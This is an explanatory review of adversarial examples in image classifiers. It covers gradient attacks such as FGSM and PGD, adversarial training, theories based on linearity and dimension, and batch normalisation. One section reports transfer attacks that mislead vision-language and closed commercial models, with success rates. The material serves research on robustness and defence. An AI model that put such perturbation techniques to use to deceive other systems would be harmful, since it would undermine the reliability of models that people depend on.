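# Adversarial Examples: Predictive Patterns in the Data or Artifacts of the Network?

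## What adversarial examples are and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda led an image classifier to label it a gibbon with high confidence. People see the same panda in both versions. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the pattern is too weak for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

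Researchers have known about such images since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. On one view, networks learn patterns in photographs that predict the right label but that people do not notice, so an attacker who changes the pattern changes the network's answer. Other views blame the network's near-linear arithmetic, its design, or the way engineers train it.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, for a total of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. A classifier is a function from those numbers to one score per class. A neural network computes this function in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A last step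 converts the final scores to probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the label.

The weights, written θ, come from training. A loss function L(θ, x, y) gives a large number when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of image x. Standard training searches for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

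The computer searches for good weights by using gradients to calculate how a tiny change to each weight would alter the loss. It moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting network does very well on new photographs of the same kind. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network trained this way. But the training objective does not cover artificial images that are very close to a training photograph.

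In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for small changes to an image that would make a network misclassify it. They used a general-purpose optimisation routine that kept every pixel within its valid range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report that the routine reliably found adversarial examples, and that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the eye could not tell them from the originals. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including networks with a different design and networks trained on a different subset of the data. This property, called transfer, is hard to reconcile with the view that each adversarial example exploits an accident of one training run. Szegedy's group also fooled shallow softmax regression, which has a single layer of weighted sums, so depth alone cannot be the cause. Goodfellow and his co-authors concluded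 that modern classifiers "are not learning the true underlying concepts" behind the labels, but researchers disagree about what they learn instead.

### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

Comparing attacks requires a limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The change is called the perturbation, δ, and the limit on its size is the perturbation budget, ε. Researchers mostly use two measures of this size.

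The per-pixel measure (the ℓ∞ norm) caps the change to any single colour value. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The total-length measure (the ℓ2 norm) caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a limit of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 steps in all 3,072 values at once, or 127 steps in just one. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7, so the 8/255 limit allows a larger total change than the 0.5 limit.

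Training calculates how to change a network's weights to improve its predictions. An attacker uses the same kind of calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, within a limit on how much the image may change. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who starts with a picture of an airplane, calculates which small pixel changes would raise the probability of "cat", and makes those changes.

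Projected gradient descent, the usual method, makes many such pushes. It starts from the original image plus a little random noise inside the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then clips any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to the edge. Then it does the same again from the new image:

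$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations and Π is the clipping operation. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8, and attacked with twenty steps. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many different points with nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare perturbation with much higher loss.

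As written, the attack is untargeted, so it succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

Standard training holds up badly. A network for recognising handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to 99.2% accuracy, fell to 6.4% under a single large gradient step with a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. Their remedy was adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training objective:

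$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, the computer attacks each batch of training images, then updates the weights to label the attacked versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, this gave a clean accuracy (on unaltered images) of 87.3% and a robust accuracy (under attack within the budget) of 45.8%. The method made the network more resistant to attack but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by about eight points.

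### What counts as a mistake

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the literature has never used the term "adversarial example" consistently. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) require a very slight modification, and add that "in many cases" people fail to notice it. The OpenAI article defines the term more broadly, as an input that an attacker designs to make the model err. Gilmer's and Elsayed's groups both adopt this broader definition.

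The definition therefore does not require the change to be invisible or the resulting answer to be one that people would reject, though many readers assume both conditions. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who crops a boxing broadcast to get it past a copyright filter and does not care whether viewers notice the cropping. Plain black-and-white stripes could also make a vehicle's depth-estimating software misjudge the distance to an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Elsayed and colleagues insist on leaving out both conditions because either one would rule out, by definition, adversarial examples that work on people, and whether such examples exist is an open empirical question.

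That leaves the question of what makes an answer wrong. Some questions have factual answers, such as whether a number is prime, but a perturbed photograph is no longer a photograph of anything, so its correct label is a matter of convention. Elsayed and colleagues use the label that people gave to the clean image, assuming that a small perturbation does not change the true class. This convention is reasonable only when the perturbation budget is small. As Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, and it then means little to call the classifier's answer wrong.

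### Whether current models remain vulnerable

They do, though by how much depends on the defence and on what counts as success.

Adversarial training for image classifiers has improved a good deal. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry against the same strong set of attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, against Mądry's 45.8% in 2017 under a weaker test. It still mislabels about one attacked picture in four, while the best standard model labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly. On ImageNet, the models' robust accuracy averages 46.7% at 4/255, half the perturbation size used for CIFAR-10. The robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard models of the same or similar design, by an average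 of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, usually process the image with an encoder first. A common choice is CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP without a defence has a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 0.00% on ImageNet and 2.69% on average over fifteen datasets, while adversarially tuned versions average between 37% and 44%. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) finds that LLaVA, an open vision-language model with a CLIP encoder, also fails almost completely at a perturbation size of 8/255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows that attacking the encoder alone is enough to mislead the whole model.

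Commercial models are harder to attack because outsiders cannot compute their gradients and must rely on transfer from other models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used five open models to make targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255, and in August 2026 asked closed models to describe the perturbed images. The attack succeeded on 56% to 61% of images with three versions of GPT-5.6, 76% with Claude Opus 5 and 81% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports a similar test in which three commercial models described a perturbed panda as a dog.

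Jia's group counted an attack as successful if another model gave the description of the altered image a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to a description of the target image. With a threshold of 0.9, a different attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3.3% of the time on GPT-5.4, 4.6% on Gemini 3 Flash and 15% on Claude Opus 4.6, all in their slower "thinking" modes. Current attacks can therefore often shift a description toward the wrong subject, but they seldom make the model report the target scene in full. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also found a difference between generations, with the small GPT-5 models resisting transferred attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models.

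### The facts to explain and the possible sources

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation is widely accepted, and they list what a good one would have to cover. The most basic fact on their list is that essentially all neural networks have adversarial examples. The 2026 results extend this to models far larger and more capable than those Szegedy's group attacked.

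Perturbations also tend to look like noise. The panda's shows no meaningful shape even when magnified. But perturbations built to work on many models or from many viewpoints sometimes look like something recognizable, and these exceptions may matter. Elsayed and colleagues cite an image of a cat that gained visibly computer-like parts when it was altered to pass as a computer.

Adversarial examples also transfer between models with different designs, training sets and even learning methods. For instance, examples made for a neural network can fool a decision tree. How well they transfer varies widely. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with examples made on a copy with standard training, its accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples made on a second adversarially trained copy lowered it to 64.2%. An explanation of transfer should include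 why the source network's training matters so much.

Finally, people seem immune to adversarial examples. In early 2018 this was commonly assumed, but nobody had tested it thoroughly, and later experiments in which people saw the images only briefly complicate it. Still, nobody mistakes the altered panda for a gibbon, so a theory in which the perturbation contains real evidence for "gibbon" must explain why people do not respond to it.

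The vulnerability could come from any of four places, and every trained network has all four at once.

- The training data may contain faint patterns that predict the labels, in which case any accurate learner will tend to use them. Vulnerability should then follow the pictures: change the training images, keep the design and the training method, and robustness should change. Better still would be a demonstration that perturbations can teach a fresh network something true about unaltered photographs.
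- If the architecture is at fault, swapping the design while keeping the data should help. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report a case of this. Averaging several models or randomly disabling units during training made little difference, but RBF networks, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern, can be much less vulnerable.
- The training procedure is a suspect if the same network with the same photographs becomes robust under a different objective. Adversarial training does this. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because it penalises reliance on anything an attacker can alter, whatever led the network to rely on it in the first place.
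- The dimension of the input may be enough by itself, since more pixels give an attacker more places to make tiny changes. At 4/255 per value, a perturbation of a 32 × 32 colour picture can have a length of 0.87, and one of a 224 × 224 picture 6.1. If this is the cause, the same photographs should become easier to attack at higher resolution, for every kind of learner.

Transfer alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because two networks trained on similar photographs usually also share a training method and a pixel count, and do much of the same arithmetic.

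## Linearity and high dimension as causes

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise because networks respond too linearly to their inputs. When a linear function has thousands of inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. Researchers had first guessed that deep networks were too non-linear, leaving pockets of wrong answers next to almost every image. The linearity argument does not depend on what the images contain, so it at first seems to compete with the idea that networks learn faint predictive patterns.

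### How small changes add up

The argument starts from the fact that an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. A sensible classifier should therefore give the same answer when every value changes by less than that. On this premise, the natural way to limit an attacker is to cap the change to each value, and the cap stays the same however many values the image has.

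The second premise concerns a single linear unit, the weighted sum from which networks are built. With weights w and input x its output is w·x, and a perturbation δ adds w·δ. Each value contributes its own product wᵢδᵢ, whatever happens to the others. The attacker therefore does best by moving every value the full distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

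Here n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The cap ε does not depend on n, but the total grows with n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255, the aligned change shifts the output by 3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 96m. If each value instead changes by 8/255 with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. When the weights are all of size m, the typical shift is then only √3,072 × 8/255 × m, or about 1.7m. The two changes are equally faint to the eye, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect. This is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same strength.

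The third premise is that real networks are linear enough for this to matter. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged and replace negative values with zero, so the network's output is made of linear pieces. Engineers chose them because gradients travel through them easily. Older sigmoid units have a curved response, but engineers tune those networks to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that models that are easy to optimize are also easy to perturb.

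### The fast gradient sign method

If networks are nearly linear, an attack designed for a linear function should work on them. Near an image x, the loss after a small change is approximately

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

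This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation and one step, while projected gradient descent needs many of each. It finds the worst perturbation within the budget for a linear two-class model. For a deep network, how well it works depends on how accurate the linear approximation is.

The attack raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. Tests on the full MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 tasks included maxout networks, which are deep networks built from linear pieces, much like ReLU networks.

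| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 (rescaled pixels) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A budget of 0.25 is large, a quarter of the pixel range, but people can still read the digits because the originals are almost pure black and white.

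An experiment also tested the coin-toss calculation. A maxout network trained on images with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of attacked images. Adversarial training cut the error rate for the same kind of model from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The radial basis function (RBF) network is the control because its units are not linear. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. This fits the linear account, but the comparison is weak because an RBF network differs from a maxout network in many ways besides curvature. It generalises poorly, and the deeper versions the group tried with enough curvature to resist the attack could not even fit the training set. A single straight step is also a poor attack on a function this curved, so a better attack might have been more effective.

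Linearity also offered an explanation for transfer. If the direction of the perturbation matters rather than the exact point it reaches, then any two models with similar weights will share adversarial examples. On this account, the weights are similar because the models learned the same task. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a test using images that fooled the deep maxout network. When softmax regression also misclassified an image, it chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network. The deep network therefore shares many of its mistakes with a linear model trained on the same digits.

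### The objection that the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, were not convinced that the arithmetic implies vulnerability. The attacker's contribution w·δ grows with the number of inputs, but so can the image's own contribution w·x, and the label depends on how the two compare.

Suppose that the pixel values fed to the 3,072-input unit differ from mid-grey by about a quarter of the range. If the picture's pattern is unrelated to the weights, its contribution is a sum of terms with random signs, about 14m, which is much smaller than the attacker's 96m. If the picture matches the sign of the weights at every point, its contribution is 768m and the attack hardly matters. The contribution of an unrelated picture grows with √n, while that of a matching picture grows with n, as fast as the attack. The number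 of pixels alone is therefore not enough to determine which case applies.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits required perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many pixels.

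They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Pushing a picture towards the other class turns its right half grey and then the opposite colour, and a person would agree with each change of label. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs therefore need not have adversarial examples. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows precisely how the existence of attacks that leave the true label unchanged depends on how well the learned weights line up with the rule that generated the labels.

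Tanay and Griffin proposed boundary tilting as an alternative. In their account, the training images lie on a nearly flat sheet in a much larger space, and a classifier's boundary is a wall that cuts across the sheet. The wall can stand upright or tilt until it almost lies on the sheet, and every image keeps its label as long as the wall meets the sheet along the same line. But when the wall is tilted, a short move off the sheet is enough to cross it. By their formula, if the images vary a million times less (in variance) in the direction of the tilt than across the sheet, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels, but leaves a typical image at about a sixth of its former distance from the boundary.

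In their experiments, overfitting during training caused the boundary to tilt. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with noise and retrained the classifier. With regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme solutions, the boundary barely tilted. Without regularisation, the classifier separated even the noise pictures perfectly, but its boundary tilted by 97% of a right angle and faint high-frequency perturbations fooled the classifier. These perturbations looked much like the ones that fool deep networks, although the model was linear.

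Overfitting cannot fully explain even their own results, because a strongly tilted boundary can still classify new images accurately. When they rescaled each pixel before training, the error on new digits fell to 1.2%, but the boundary was still tilted by 95% of a right angle. Adversarial examples can also lie on the data manifold, the curved equivalent of the sheet. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a 2019 result by David Stutz and colleagues, who found some there.

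Much of the linear account still holds after this criticism. The sum is correct, the attack derived from it works, and extreme non-linearity isn't needed to explain why faint changes have large effects. But the criticism does refute the claim that linearity and enough inputs are sufficient to produce adversarial examples. A full explanation must also account for why the weights spread over many pixels in a pattern that the image itself matches so poorly.

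### Networks that have learned nothing

Random weights can produce such a pattern, and theorists have studied that case closely. They set a ReLU network's weights at random and calculate how far any given input must move before the output changes sign. The network is not trained on any data.

The core of the reasoning is short. For a ReLU network without constant offsets, the output equals the gradient times the input exactly, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Because the weights are random, the gradient points in a more or less random direction, and in d dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input. The output is therefore small compared with what the gradient could produce:

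$$|f(x)| \approx \frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing the size of the output by the gradient's length gives the step needed to bring the output to zero, about ‖x‖/√d. A slightly longer step flips the sign. For an image with 3,072 values, the step is about 1/55 of the image's length, up to constant factors. If the pixel values are around half the range, the step is about 0.5 long, which is also a common limit on the total length of a perturbation for CIFAR-10.

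This works only if the gradient stays nearly the same along the way, which is the hard part to prove. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided this requirement for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient stays large near the input, so following it downhill must soon flip the output's sign. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough to flip the sign in two-layer networks, including very wide ones. When they tested 10,000 random inputs on networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and hidden units, every output flipped. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended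 the proof to any fixed number of layers, for a wide range of widths. They also found that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so the sign no longer flips. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result beyond ReLU units.

These theorems show that this kind of sensitivity does not require predictive patterns in the data. A network with random weights has learned no patterns, yet a tiny step in the input changes its output.

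But the theorems do not explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks with independent random weights have unrelated gradients, so a step that flips one network's output should have almost no effect on the other's. Bubeck and colleagues derive a single direction that works for nearly all inputs, but they calculate it from the weights of the particular network. Something that training gives networks in common must cause separately trained ones to misclassify the same adversarial images. The theorems also do not explain why trained networks classify almost all natural images correctly but misclassify images very close to them, since a random network has no correct answers to begin with.

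### From random weights to trained ones

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. The evidence that they do is decent but mixed.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, then attacked 1,000 images. They had scaled each image to a length of 28, for which the theory suggests a step of roughly one unit. For most images they found an adversarial example within a few units, which agrees with the theory to within an order of magnitude.

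Some of the initial randomness can also be expected to last through training. Each gradient update to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of training images, so plain training never changes the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of those images. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that a small perturbation in these perpendicular directions can flip the output when the weights there are random. This is an idealised case, because natural photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace.

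The most direct test went against the linear account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where a network passes from one linear piece to the next on the line between an image and its fast-gradient version. The two images lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this "falsifies the fundamental assumption" of the linear explanation. The result does refute the strict version, in which both images lie on one linear piece. It is compatible with the approximate version, because the line also crosses many pieces in the random networks used in the proofs. The proofs require only that the slope change little in total, which the number of crossings does not measure.

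Adversarial training shows the limits of linearity as an explanation more clearly. A network trained against single-step attacks can resist them and still fail against an attack that takes many small steps, as Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge. The network's loss must curve enough around each image to make the first gradient a poor guide for the attack. Removing linearity around each image therefore does not eliminate adversarial examples, although linearity does make them easy to find.

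### What more pixels do

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the original argument about dimension. In the formula εmn, the shift in a unit's output grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the weights stay the same size. But engineers initialize a unit with n inputs using weights of about 1/√n, because otherwise the signals would grow from layer to layer. The aligned change then shifts the output by ε × n × 1/√n, or ε√n. With a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 1.7 for a 32 × 32 colour picture and 12 for a 224 × 224 one, while the unit's typical output stays the same.

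They proved that this √d growth holds at the start of training for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of almost any layout. The proof does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections break one of its assumptions.

To see whether training changes the effect of input dimension, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, then trained similar convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size. The summed gradient, which determines the damage from a small per-pixel attack, still grew with √d after training, and so did vulnerability. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually eliminated it.

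Extra pixels made no difference with the enlarged MNIST digits, and the contrast with this result probably comes from the learner, since the larger pictures held essentially no new information in either experiment. A regularised linear classifier can stretch its weights along with the picture, so that the signal and the effect of the attack grow together. The convolutional networks evidently did not do this under standard training, and adversarial training pushed them towards it. The datasets and attacks differ too, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but it suggests that pixel count causes harm through the design and training of the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly conclude that one should look for what is wrong with "our classifiers, not with our images". They point out that higher resolution ought to help a classifier, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat one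 another.

### Theorems about every possible classifier

In another group of results, adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space itself. These results rest on concentration of measure: in many dimensions, almost all of a shape's volume or surface lies close to any sizeable part of it. For example, the bound in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, implies that for any region covering half of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, all but about one in seven million points on the sphere lie within 0.1 of that region. If a classifier gives points in that region a different label from the rest, almost every point on the sphere is a short step from that label, however the classifier works.

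In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions, a task simple enough to analyze exactly. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, so they don't require a decision boundary that tilts toward the manifold from outside.

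They then proved a limit for any classifier of these spheres. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions allows an average distance of about 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate must fall to about two in a million. On this view adversarial examples are what a small error rate looks like in many dimensions, and robustness improves only as ordinary accuracy becomes extreme.

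High dimension alone does not force a classifier to fail, even on the spheres. The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a classifier can separate the spheres without any. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network built from squared terms on unlimited data, it became perfect and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points it did not become perfect, although it still classified 20 million test points correctly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between points to construct a feature that also separates the spheres almost perfectly under attack.

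Photographs are a harder case for the theory. The guarantee in Shafahi and colleagues says that a random point of a class is either misclassified or within ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least

$$1 - V_c\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The factor V_c measures how tightly the class bunches together compared with an even spread over the sphere, for which it equals 1. Photographs of cats fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, so their V_c could be large enough to cancel the exponential and leave no guarantee. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues make this objection and add that images bunch more tightly as resolution rises. In the version for pixel values between 0 and 1, the basic bound is negative at the usual per-pixel budget of 8/255, even for evenly spread data, so it gives no guarantee. A tighter form can still give a useful bound when there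 are many classes.

Daniely and Schacham raise a different difficulty. Adversarial examples are puzzling because people do the same task without being fooled, but a theorem under which every classifier must fail would apply to people too. If people really are robust, the theorem's assumptions cannot hold for the images in question. Concentration also shows only that adversarial examples exist nearby. As *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* observes, it does not explain why one gradient step finds them. The linear account explains this better.

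Recent work supports the link between dimension and adversarial examples but doubts that the concentration theorems fully explain it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) finds in experiments that higher dimension makes adversarial examples easier to produce and to steer towards a chosen label, but that key assumptions of the theorems fail in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere results alone probably don't explain practical adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues had themselves argued that the distribution of the data, more than its dimension, is the main cause.

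### Whether linearity competes with the data

Linearity mostly does not settle whether adversarial examples come from predictive patterns in the data or artifacts of the network. The sum ε Σ|wᵢ| explains how a faint change can have a large effect once a network has spread its weights over thousands of pixels, but not why the weights are spread out. The reason might be that many faint patterns in the photographs predict the label and an accurate learner uses them all. The weights might also be left over from random initialization, or result from overfitting, gradient descent's tendency to find certain solutions, or interference between features inside the network. The fast gradient sign method would work in each of these cases.

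In the experiment with black-and-white pictures, the classifier was always linear and had 10,000 inputs. It had no adversarial examples when trained on clean data, but it had strong ones when trained with 5% noise pictures and no regularisation. The data and the training determined the weights, and because the classifier was linear, those weights made it vulnerable.

The two accounts do conflict over whether a perturbation exploits leftover randomness in one network's weights or patterns in the photographs that the weights reflect. If it exploits patterns, it should also affect other networks trained on similar photographs, often producing the same wrong label, whereas a perturbation that exploits randomness should not transfer. On the MNIST digits, softmax regression and the deep maxout network gave the same wrong label far more often than they would have if their weights were unrelated,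 so random weights cannot account for these matching errors, although they can make a network fragile.

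## How network design, training method and training images change vulnerability

Arithmetic explains how faint changes add up, but not why training produces weights that allow this. To find out, researchers vary either the network's design, the training method or the training images, keep the other two fixed, and attack the resulting network. Each of the three can change robust accuracy a great deal, though the size of the effect often depends on the other two.

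### Batch normalisation

Deep networks are awkward to train because a change to one layer's weights alters the scale of everything the later layers receive. Batch normalisation, or batch norm, corrects for this. For each unit it takes the value h, subtracts the mean μ over the batch of images in use, and divides by the standard deviation σ:

$$\tilde h = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+\beta$$

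The network learns γ and β during training, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Networks with these layers usually train faster and are often slightly more accurate.

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019) compares networks trained with and without batch normalization layers. Most of them use VGG, a convolutional design that was developed independently of batch norm and so still works without it. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) repeats the comparison on more designs.

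| Network and images | Budget | Clean accuracy, without → with | Robust accuracy, without → with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | about 2/255 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 52.9% → 35.7% | Galloway and colleagues |
| VGG, 13 layers, CIFAR-10 | about 2/255 | 91.7% → 93.0% | 40.3% → 28.5% | Galloway and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | length 0.25 | 92.2% → 95.6% | 29.2% → 9.2% | Benz and colleagues |
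| ResNet-50, ImageNet | length 0.25 | 71.6% → 76.5% | 28.0% → 19.5% | Benz and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1/255 | 71.6% → 76.5% | 2.2% → 0.5% | Benz and colleagues |

Batch norm consistently makes networks much more vulnerable, but it cannot be the origin of the problem. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 without batch norm still fails almost completely when each colour value changes by a single step (last row).

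One network might also score higher than another under attack because its gradients are less useful to the attacker, which makes its adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. Researchers call this gradient masking. Galloway and colleagues tested for it by attacking each network with examples made on the other. Examples made on an 11-layer ImageNet network with batch norm left the version without it at 58.8% accuracy, while examples made on the version without batch norm left the normalised version at 42.4%. They concluded that masking was not the explanation.

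Their own numbers allow another reading, in which the transfer test may reflect the source network as much as the target. Examples made on the unnormalised network did more damage to every other network in the test, normalised or not. Against examples from that source, a 13-layer target with batch norm did better than one without, at 42.9% against 37.8%. Benz and colleagues also found that the source matters. A standard iterative attack computed on a ResNet-50 without batch norm fooled six ImageNet networks 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% when the source had batch norm. Random noise is better evidence because it needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10 it left the 8-layer VGG at 79% without batch norm and 73% with it, but on ImageNet batch norm helped in some cases and hurt in others.

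*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) proposes that batch norm makes networks more vulnerable because adversarial images shift the statistics it has to estimate. That may be part of the explanation, but Benz and colleagues found that layer, instance and group normalisation do similar damage, even though they take their averages within a single image and do not depend on the batch. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 had 29.2% robust accuracy without normalisation and between 6.4% and 10.8% with these three methods.

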